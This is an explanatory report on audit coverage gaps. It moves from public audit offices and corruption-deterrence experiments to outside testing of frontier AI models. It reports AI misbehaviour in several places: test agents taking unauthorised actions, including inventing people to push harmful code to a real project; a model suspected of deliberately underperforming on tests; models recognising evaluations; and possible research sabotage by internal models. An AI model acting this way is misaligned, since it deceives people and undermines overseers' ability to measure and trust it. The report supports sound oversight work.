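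Future gaps are more sensitive. Suppose an office audits 10 of its 30 bodies each year. If it uses a fixed rotation, a body audited this year knows it won't be audited for the next two, even if the office publishes nothing. If it picks ten at random each year, every body has a one-in-three chance of an audit next year, and a list of last year's gaps doesn't reveal which ones will be chosen. An office that picks at random can therefore publish what it missed and keep its next selection private, though this limits legislators' ability to check its plans in advance.

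A list could also help outsiders, such as hackers looking for agencies whose security nobody has evaluated. This is a reasonable worry, but the White House already published low security scores by agency, which would be more useful to an attacker than "N/A". If naming a body would create a real danger, the auditor could name it privately to a committee and publish only the totals.

Another objection is that auditors will use the list to ask for money. They choose which audits to drop and can describe the losses in alarming terms. Canada's auditor named the five dropped audits while seeking a larger budget, and the office's latest plan, written after it got the money, gives no target number for performance audits. This is weak evidence of a motive, but it shows why disclosure should not depend on whether an auditor is seeking something at the time. Requiring the same list every year, whatever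 the budget, would make self-serving claims easier to detect. Legislators could also ask someone other than the auditor to check the causes it gives for dropping audits.

Some special pleading may still be justified. In the INTOSAI Development Initiative's survey, only 53% of audit offices said they had enough money, and 44% reported government interference in their budgets. At 74% of offices, the budget goes first to the finance ministry, which sets the amount before the legislature sees it. For those auditors, a public list of missed work may be one of the few ways to make their case directly to legislators.

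The list can also be unfair to the bodies on it. Readers might have taken Cape Town's late audit as a sign of bad accounts, when the cause was a dispute and the opinion turned out to be clean. It is better to give the specific cause of each delay and update the entry when the audit is finished than to leave such bodies off, which would make the list less reliable.

Legislators may not read long lists of missing audits. Sorting the lists by budget and by years without an audit result would help them find the serious cases. South Africa's list already shows which bodies are repeatedly late. If the audit office added each body's budget, an MP could see whether a missing audit concerned a small college or the national airline.

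## Does thinner audit coverage change how the audited behave?

In field experiments in Indonesia and Brazil, officials stole less when they expected an audit. A coverage gap can therefore cause wrongdoing as well as hide it from a legislature. The size of the effect depends on whether auditors can prove wrongdoing and whether anyone then punishes it. For some kinds of misconduct, researchers found no effect.

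### A simple deterrence calculation

Economists often assume that people weigh what they can gain from breaking a rule against the penalty they expect:

expected penalty = chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the theft × fine

Suppose an official can steal $1,500. The auditor visits 20% of public bodies each year at random, an audit detects a theft half the time, and the fine is $20,000. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $2,000, which is more than the official would gain by stealing.

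| Situation | Chance of an audit | Expected penalty | Does stealing $1,500 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal coverage | 20% | $2,000 | No |
| Coverage halves | 10% | $1,000 | Yes |
| The body learns it is exempt | 0% | $0 | Yes |

Halving coverage halves the expected penalty, but it doesn't necessarily double the amount of theft. In this example, only officials who could gain between $1,000 and $2,000 change their behaviour. A legislature could restore the old deterrent by doubling the fine. That would not work on a body that knows it is exempt, because its expected penalty from an audit is zero however large the fine. Its officials can be caught only in other ways, for example by a whistleblower.

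Officials respond to how likely they think an audit is, which may differ from the actual likelihood. A quiet cut in coverage may change their behavior little until they notice that auditors have stopped coming, whereas a public exemption could change it immediately.

### Indonesian villages that were certain of an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. Before work began, 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others had the usual audit chance of about 4%.

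Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road cost to build, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without any theft.

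On average, 27.7% of spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. One of Olken's analyses of the roads alone found a difference of only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimates were more consistent, at about nine points, when they included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls.

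The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, since villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, perhaps because the penalties were weak. Auditors found a fault in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were procedural, such as missing receipts, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. The main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years.

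Officials also seem to have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in the audited villages than in the others. Olken considered whether officials hired relatives because they were better workers, but thought the evidence pointed towards favouritism.

Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggested that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit for much less money, but the experiment did not test any level between 4% and 100%. If Olken is right, an office that cuts its coverage from 100% to 50% loses much less deterrence than one that cuts it from 25% to almost nothing.

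Residents may partly make up for a missing audit. Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials account for their spending, but this had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) built on the same experiment and found that efforts to involve villagers greatly reduced missing spending only where there was no audit.

### Brazilian towns with a one-in-four chance

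Even a chance of an audit can deter corruption. Zamboni and Litschig designed an experiment with Brazil's federal audit agency, which chooses municipalities for audit by public lottery (*Audit risk and rent extraction*, 2018). In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. Each therefore had a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% elsewhere. Zamboni and Litschig then compared the 30 audited municipalities with up to 90 others that the agency audited at around the same time.

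| Measure | At about 5% risk | Change at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | Down about 10 points |
| Share of purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | Down about 15 points |
| Households that health workers visited less often than the required once a month | About 50% | No clear change |
| Families whose cash benefit was wrong for their income | 14% | No clear change |

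Zamboni and Litschig attribute the differences to how easily auditors can prove wrongdoing and how severe the penalties are. Officials must document each step of a purchase, so auditors can prove wrongdoing, and the penalties include prison. A health worker can dispute a patient's complaint about missed visits, and at most risks losing their job. Most families were already following the benefit rules, perhaps because neighbours and local staff can easily see how many children they have and roughly what they earn.

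The health result is imprecise, and the true effect on missed visits could be anything from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of the same size. The purchasing result is firmer, but it relies on what auditors found. Some officials may have hidden corruption better instead of stopping it, and others may have moved it to state or local money, which the federal agency does not audit.

Zamboni and Litschig found no sign that municipalities in the high-risk group received less federal money or spent it differently. But *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018), which also used a policy experiment in Brazil, found that mayors asked for less infrastructure money when an audit was more likely. More auditing could therefore prevent some useful projects as well as corrupt ones.

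The extra audits still look like good value. Raising the audit risk for all 120 municipalities took 24 more audits than usual and cost about $1.2 million in total. Zamboni and Litschig estimate that the audits saved $6 million even if only a tenth of the money involved in corruption was lost.

### What mayors learn from past audits

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used Brazil's regular audit lotteries to study what happens after the auditors leave. It compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Those audited before had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but there was no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored supplies.

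The lottery gave both groups the same chance of an audit, but Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors did not know the odds and judged them partly from experience. The number of lotteries depended on the federal budget and ranged from one to seven a year. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5%, but there was no such effect in places without local media.

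Audits also made later police or court action about 20% more likely. In the economists' model, fear of legal penalties accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption, and fear of losing votes for most of the rest.

They also used the model to simulate raising the chance of an audit by ten percentage points, which would roughly double it. Simulated corruption fell by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who could not stand again. A similar cut in coverage might therefore increase corruption noticeably, but the economists did not simulate one, and they warn that their results depend on assumptions about how mayors form their beliefs.

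Brazil's rules also exempt a municipality from several lotteries after an audit. However, auditors check the previous three or four years of federal funding, so they may later examine money that a mayor spent while exempt. This safeguard fails if the gap between audits is much longer than the period auditors check, as it could be for the Australian agencies that might wait 20 years.

### Audits that take place but can't be trusted

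Coverage can look good on paper even when the audits deter very little. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at about half of 473 plants:

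- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the honesty of the individual auditors.

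The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The higher fee may have been important. It averaged 45,000 rupees, and a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Plants under the normal system paid about 24,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the results.

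The reform did not increase coverage. In both groups, around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. Pollution fell because the audits became more reliable, which raised the chance of detection. This strengthens the case for fewer, fuller audits when money is short.

### Random or risk-based selection?

In the earlier example, the auditor chose bodies at random, and a 20% chance of an audit was enough to deter every official who could steal $1,500. Now suppose the auditor does the same number of audits but announces that all of them will be in one half of the bodies. Officials in that half face a 40% chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $4,000, while officials in the other half can steal with no risk from auditors.

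Spreading audits evenly isn't always better, though. If each official could steal $3,000, a 20% chance of an audit for everyone would deter nobody, while a 40% chance for half of them would deter that half. An office with very thin coverage may therefore deter more by giving some bodies a credible warning than by giving all of them a small chance of being audited. Brazil's audit agency did something similar when it wrote to the 120 mayors.

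Choosing by risk can also make each visit more useful. During their audit experiment, Duflo and colleagues also increased the number of government inspections at some Gujarat plants. They later reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that inspectors' freedom to choose which plants to visit mattered more than the number of visits. This fits with the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which meant that inspecting a randomly chosen plant would often have had little effect.

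A weakness of risk-based selection is that bodies the auditor considers safe may work out that they won't be audited. The results also give a legislature little information about the bodies left out, whereas random selection lets it estimate how common a problem is among all bodies, audited or not.

An office can combine random and risk-based selection. Brazil's agency picks municipalities at random but sends larger teams to those with many complaints. An office can also reserve some audits for a random draw. Suppose it can audit 20 of 100 bodies. It picks the 15 riskiest and draws five of the other 85 at random, so each of the 85 has about a 6% chance of an audit. With the same detection rate and fine as before, the expected penalty is only about $590, too little to deter a $1,500 theft. The random audits would still be worth doing, mainly to show whether the office was right to consider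 those bodies safe.

### Where the findings may not apply

The experiments in Indonesia and Brazil tested what happens when the risk of an audit rises, but a budget cut lowers that risk. Lowering it may not reverse the effects of raising it. A town that has set up proper purchasing procedures because of an audit might keep them for years after the auditors stop coming.

The bodies in these studies were also mostly small and local. A village road is a single project with a few people in charge, who know that an audit will be about them. In a national ministry, the person who benefits from poor controls may be several levels away from anyone who would suffer from a bad report. But large bodies often have internal auditors and attract more press attention, so losing one outside audit may matter less.

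The clearest results concern theft and corrupt purchasing, where officials choose to break the rules and auditors can find evidence in documents. Much of what public auditors examine is not deliberate wrongdoing of this kind. The small US agencies with no dedicated computer staff could not have fixed their security just because they feared an evaluation. For them, a missing audit probably does more harm by leaving problems undiscovered than by weakening deterrence. The lack of any clear effect on mismanagement in Brazil also suggests this.

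Finally, the effects may fade or change as audits become routine. Olken warned that villages could build relationships with auditors and learn to bribe them, and suggested rotating auditors often. Zamboni and Litschig, summarizing the research, report that in Puerto Rico, where officials know in advance when auditors will come, audits shortly before an election cut corruption by about 67%, but the difference had disappeared by later audits. They also describe a scheme in India that recorded whether nurses came to work. It reduced absence at first, but within 18 months its own administrators had undermined it until it had no effect.

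## Which frontier AI developers and systems does no outside auditor examine?

Outsiders tested the latest flagship AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in autumn 2026. xAI and Microsoft have agreed to give the US government early access to their models, and Meta has pledged to work with an outside evaluator, but neither promise is evidence that anyone tested a particular model. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese laboratory is known to have made either promise. Even at the three companies with known tests, outsiders have seen much less of the models that only employees use and of how the companies train and protect their models.

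These companies are frontier AI developers, meaning they train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In a third-party audit, an organisation independent of the developer examines its systems, practices or safety claims. Most outside work today is narrower. An evaluator tests one model on a subject such as hacking or biology and reports the results.

The law usually specifies which bodies a national audit office must audit. AI evaluators mostly examine what a developer agrees to show them, so the developer has considerable influence over what can be audited.

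### Who does the testing

Two government bodies do much of this work: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the other organisations doing it as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Others specialise in one subject, as SecureBio does in biology.

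Most of the testing is voluntary. In late September 2026, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR also reports that evaluators have no uniform rules, hold much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest.

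*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments use only public information and products. Developers who give outsiders more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Gujarat's factories had similar influence over the auditors they chose and paid. Government institutes are less exposed to this influence because they don't need a developer's money, but they still need its permission to test an unreleased model.

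Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a single system. They don't think the top two levels are technically feasible yet, so some gaps at AI companies would remain for now even if every developer wanted a full audit.

### What outsiders tested

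Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

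OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its system card, the safety report that developers issue with a new model, the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's commentary on the card, mentions tests by four outside organisations. Two of the four published their own reports in early December: SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

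Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, including one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google published the report in October, after giving the model to a first group of security specialists.

| Developer and flagship | Outside examiner | Subject | Before release? | Who published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
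| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Ability to do AI research | Yes | Anthropic |
| | AISI and Frontier Design | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | Yes | OpenAI and SecureBio |
| | Sequitur Research | Biology | Yes | OpenAI |
| | AISI | Hacking | Yes | OpenAI and AISI |
| | Irregular | Hacking | Yes | OpenAI |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | External testers | Weapons risks, at least | Unclear | Google |
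| xAI, Grok 4.7 | Unconfirmed; has a CAISI agreement | | | |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed; has a CAISI agreement | | | |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 Max | Unconfirmed; signed the September accord | | | |
| Amazon | Unconfirmed | | | |
| Chinese laboratories | Unconfirmed | | | |
| *For comparison:* Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | | Not examined | |

"Unconfirmed" means a test may or may not have taken place, but AISI is known not to have examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. At least three of the seven American companies had an outside test of their latest flagship, so coverage by number of developers is between 43% and 100%. This range does not measure how thorough the tests were.

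SecureBio's work shows what an outside test can add. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to help get past that screening. With OpenAI's separate software for blocking such requests switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of them, while previous models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

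The versions with full safeguards refused every request, so the fault was in a backup layer of protection. SecureBio points out that the backup matters because attackers may get around the blocking software, and OpenAI may turn that software off for trusted customers. A developer without an outside biology test could have the same weakness and not know it.

Testers of GPT-6.2 Astra who examined the same subject reached different conclusions. In biology, Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found some scores up and others down. In hacking, Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but AISI found that the new model broke into a simulated network faster and more cheaply. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. The testers may also have measured different skills. A developer could cite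 duplication as a reason to admit fewer testers, but with only one per subject, nobody would have seen these differences.

### Agreements without a known test

CAISI has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then the agency had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total doesn't show how those evaluations were divided among the companies. CAISI could have tested all five eight times each, or only two of them 20 times each. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so the public may never learn about some of the work.

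Google gave slightly more detail when it launched Gemini 4 Argon, writing that it was "actively engaged" in the government's voluntary process for access before release, as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. This makes a CAISI test of Argon likely, though Google did not say the agency had finished one.

Low capability is a poor reason to leave xAI's Grok out of outside hacking tests. On a test of fixing security flaws in software, Grok tied for first place with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 68%. Fixing flaws is not the same as exploiting them, but the skills overlap. An auditor who chose by risk might still skip xAI and Meta if their models were much weaker than the rest, and they do trail on one broad measure of office work. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives Argon 68.9%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max 58.2% and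 xAI's Grok 4.7 55.0% on that measure.

Public scoreboards like these can hide gaps in safety testing. Anyone with access to a model can run a capability benchmark on it, so a developer that has never let in an outside safety evaluator can still have a full row of scores. Readers may take those scores as a sign that outsiders have examined the model closely.

The main obstacle to auditing Chinese laboratories is that British and American institutes have no authority over them, and a Chinese developer has little reason to hand an unreleased model to a foreign government. However, several Chinese laboratories publish their model weights, the files of numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download these and test the model without permission, which outsiders can't do with a closed American model.

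The drawback of testing published weights is that thousands of people may have already downloaded them by the time a tester finds a fault. The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, whereas if SecureBio finds a fault in an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI can fix it before launch. Published weights also reveal little about how a company protects its other models or decides what to release.

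Geography can't explain why Amazon is missing from both lists. It may have private arrangements with evaluators, or it may have none.

### When Anthropic left AISI out

Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Neither side publicly explained the decision, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes two earlier events that may have influenced it.

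A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported unauthorised actions by the previous model, Mythos 5. In 122 hacking test runs, AI agents took 19 such actions, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code during the maintainers' review, and investigators found no harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the runs did not resemble normal commercial use.

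Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Because the test had put a real project at risk, Anthropic has a plausible security reason for keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Critics could also argue that the company shut out an evaluator that had just embarrassed it.

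The other possible cause, a restriction on who could use the model, is not enough on its own to explain the change. Only selected US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, because of its abilities in hacking and biology. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though it was under a similar restriction after a US government review.

Without a stated reason, readers can't tell whether Anthropic expected a bad result or only wanted to avoid another unsafe test.

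The omission was also only partial, because METR tested the release's ability to do AI research. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the results fitted its own assessment of low risk. But METR's work did not replace AISI's. In September 2025, Anthropic had described how government researchers received models at several stages of development and looked for ways around their safeguards, which led the company to change its defences. By November 2026, AISI was again doing pre-release testing, this time on Mythos 5.2.

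### Too few evaluators for the pace of releases

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are 75 days apart. At that pace, a developer can release two flagships while an evaluator builds one hard test. AISI can use the same test network on several companies' models, which spreads the effort of building it. But, as AISI stressed, a test that a model always passes only sets a lower limit on the model's ability. AISI needs a harder network to measure how much further the next model has advanced.

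The computing cost was small by comparison. The median run cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. The scarce resource is the time of people who can design such a network. Canada's auditor had a similar shortage, with only one team able to examine cyber security. Training more specialists would take longer than paying for more runs, but it would help much more.

Limited capacity can also make an auditor's results less independent. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the previous version on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it probably could not fully automate Anthropic's AI research. But Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, got the impression that METR could not run many tests. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic, which reported that the model had solved most of an internal set of research tasks, each worth about a month of unpublished academic work. METR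 could interpret this result, but that is a weaker check than repeating the test.

A long safety report doesn't remove the need for more evaluators. Google published 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon, but Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it was often impossible to tell what the scores meant.

### Models that only employees use

AI developers use their newest models internally, often before the public can. According to OpenAI, a model that helps with research could alter test results, write flawed training data, put weaknesses into research software or mislead staff about experiments. Such work might look normal and cause no immediate harm, but could make later models less safe. If an evaluator first sees a model shortly before its public release, the model may already have done months of work inside the company.

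Developers do write about internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses unreleased models and describes the review they go through before employees use them. These are the companies' own accounts, like the self-assessments that some small US agencies submitted. Anthropic's report also includes a review of its main risk assessment by Claude, its own AI. Claude's review might catch mistakes, but it is not a third-party audit.

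METR has gone furthest in examining internal models. In November 2026, after Anthropic gave it internal data, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate concerned a model known only as Model 4, which is newer than Mythos 5.2. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. This disagreement is the best evidence that outsiders need to check what developers report about their internal models.

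The figure mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of the company's research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it decided that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a financial filing that the company had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Outsiders who knew only the released models could not have checked that expectation.

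Testing only the released version of a model can also underestimate the capabilities a company has. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. During training, Anthropic restricted gains in some skills that could speed up AI development. An evaluator with access only to the released version might have assumed that Anthropic's staff had nothing better.

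Developers control access because only they know which internal models exist, and that control is the main cause of this gap. If a company has five internal models and shows an evaluator two, the coverage is 40%, but neither the evaluator nor a legislature can calculate that without a full list.

### Training, security and the decisions of safety staff

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should do more than test models, because risk also depends on a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They want auditors to examine information security, for example, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. By September 2025, Anthropic had given UK government researchers some internal security information. That was more access than most evaluators get, but it doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic let anyone test its security.

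Training is hard to judge from the finished model. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to stay below its own threshold. Anthropic said it aimed to limit skills that could accelerate AI development. Both motives would produce the same test scores, so an auditor would need records of the training decisions, and probably interviews with the people who made them, to tell which motive Anthropic had.

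Some outside testing covers more than dangerous skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's and Apollo Research's tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI also examined how well OpenAI can monitor the model. These tests examine a model and don't cover whether managers listened when safety staff raised a problem.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard that would be to examine. In October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes this account. Whichever side is right, an auditor who interviews OpenAI's staff will learn less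 if the staff think they could be fired for answering frankly.

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers can legitimately keep many details of safety and security confidential. Thieves could use published security plans, and publishing training methods could help competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

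But that is a reason to keep evidence from the public, not from the auditor. METR saw the material and could use it in its estimate. Readers couldn't check METR's reasoning, but that is a much smaller loss than having no outside examination. Secrecy would justify refusing all outside examination only if the developer could not trust any auditor to keep the material confidential. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with firms hired to break into their computer systems.

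Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Evaluators inside a company could see internal models, training and safety decisions as they happen. CNBC reports that it was still undecided who would pay them, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

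## How do AI evaluators report work they could not finish?

Outside evaluators often have to test a new AI model with less time, access or computing power than the work needs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it limited how much they could use the model. The tests were also becoming too expensive to run because harder ones need more computing power.

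More money would solve only part of this problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It can spend the money on staff and computing, but only a developer can give it more days with an unreleased model.

### How each shortage weakens a result

When evaluators have less time or a slower connection, they repeat a test fewer times, so chance affects the result more. They also have less time to find ways to improve the model's performance, such as rewording the task or giving the model better tools. Rushed tests therefore tend to understate what a model can do. For example, a model that fails a hacking test after evaluators prepare for a day might pass after they prepare for two weeks.

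Cost can lead evaluators to drop a hard test or replace it with an easier one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so buying 20 for a test could cost $1 million to $2 million. Canal would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but could put real systems at risk.

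Models are also getting better at recognising tests, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. This weakens reassuring results, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. It matters little when a test finds a dangerous ability, because the model has then demonstrated that ability.

### What 30 clean runs can prove

Suppose an evaluator gives a model n chances to misbehave and it never does. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

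(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to 30 runs and to 3,000 runs. Its cost and time figures are based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| | 30 clean runs | 3,000 clean runs |
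|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures per million uses at that rate | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost at $168 a run | About $5,000 | About $504,000 |
| Time at 15.4 hours a run, one at a time | 19 days | Over 5 years |

In both cases the evaluator could truthfully write "we observed no failures". Most safety tests are much shorter than this one, and a developer can let evaluators run many at once. But an evaluator with a few days and a slow connection may not manage even 30 long runs.

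The rule also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. If the model recognised 2,970 of the 3,000 runs as tests, only the other 30 would be good evidence of how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested. The upper bound would go back up to 10%, and the evaluator might not know that it had.

Readers can do this calculation only if evaluators publish the number of runs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this number for an earlier simulated attack with 32 steps. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 15 runs each on budgets of up to 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but only five on budgets of up to 100 million. None completed the attack. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, so AISI had not shown that these models could not complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was later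 the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts.

### AISI's set-up error

AISI disclosed its own mistake in its December 2026 report on Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 attempts. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer computers, although they still had no login details.

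The runs are still strong evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a way in, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The error made the test easier, but readers can't tell by how much because AISI has not yet run a corrected version. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test models from both starting positions.

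Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and the systems had only the security patches available before September 2026. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well with the test's software. It had also disabled OpenAI's safeguards, so the test measured the models' underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

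AISI also thought that some limits of its testing may have lowered the models' results, which could improve with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model. On balance, it believes the models' abilities probably exceed what it published, Engadget reports.

AISI also disclosed that an infrastructure fault had cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. It reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs. Counting the interrupted run as a failure still gives a success rate of 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%.

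OpenAI responded that the public model has stricter limits than the version AISI tested and that customers need separate approval to use its hacking abilities, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. This doesn't contradict AISI, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's response would learn more about the safeguards than about what the model can do without them.

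OpenAI had been more informative about its own unfinished tests. While still assessing Astra before release, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, a level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it had therefore expanded its safeguard testing. It could have described the same incomplete results as "no conclusive evidence" of Critical ability, which would have sounded more reassuring.

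### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

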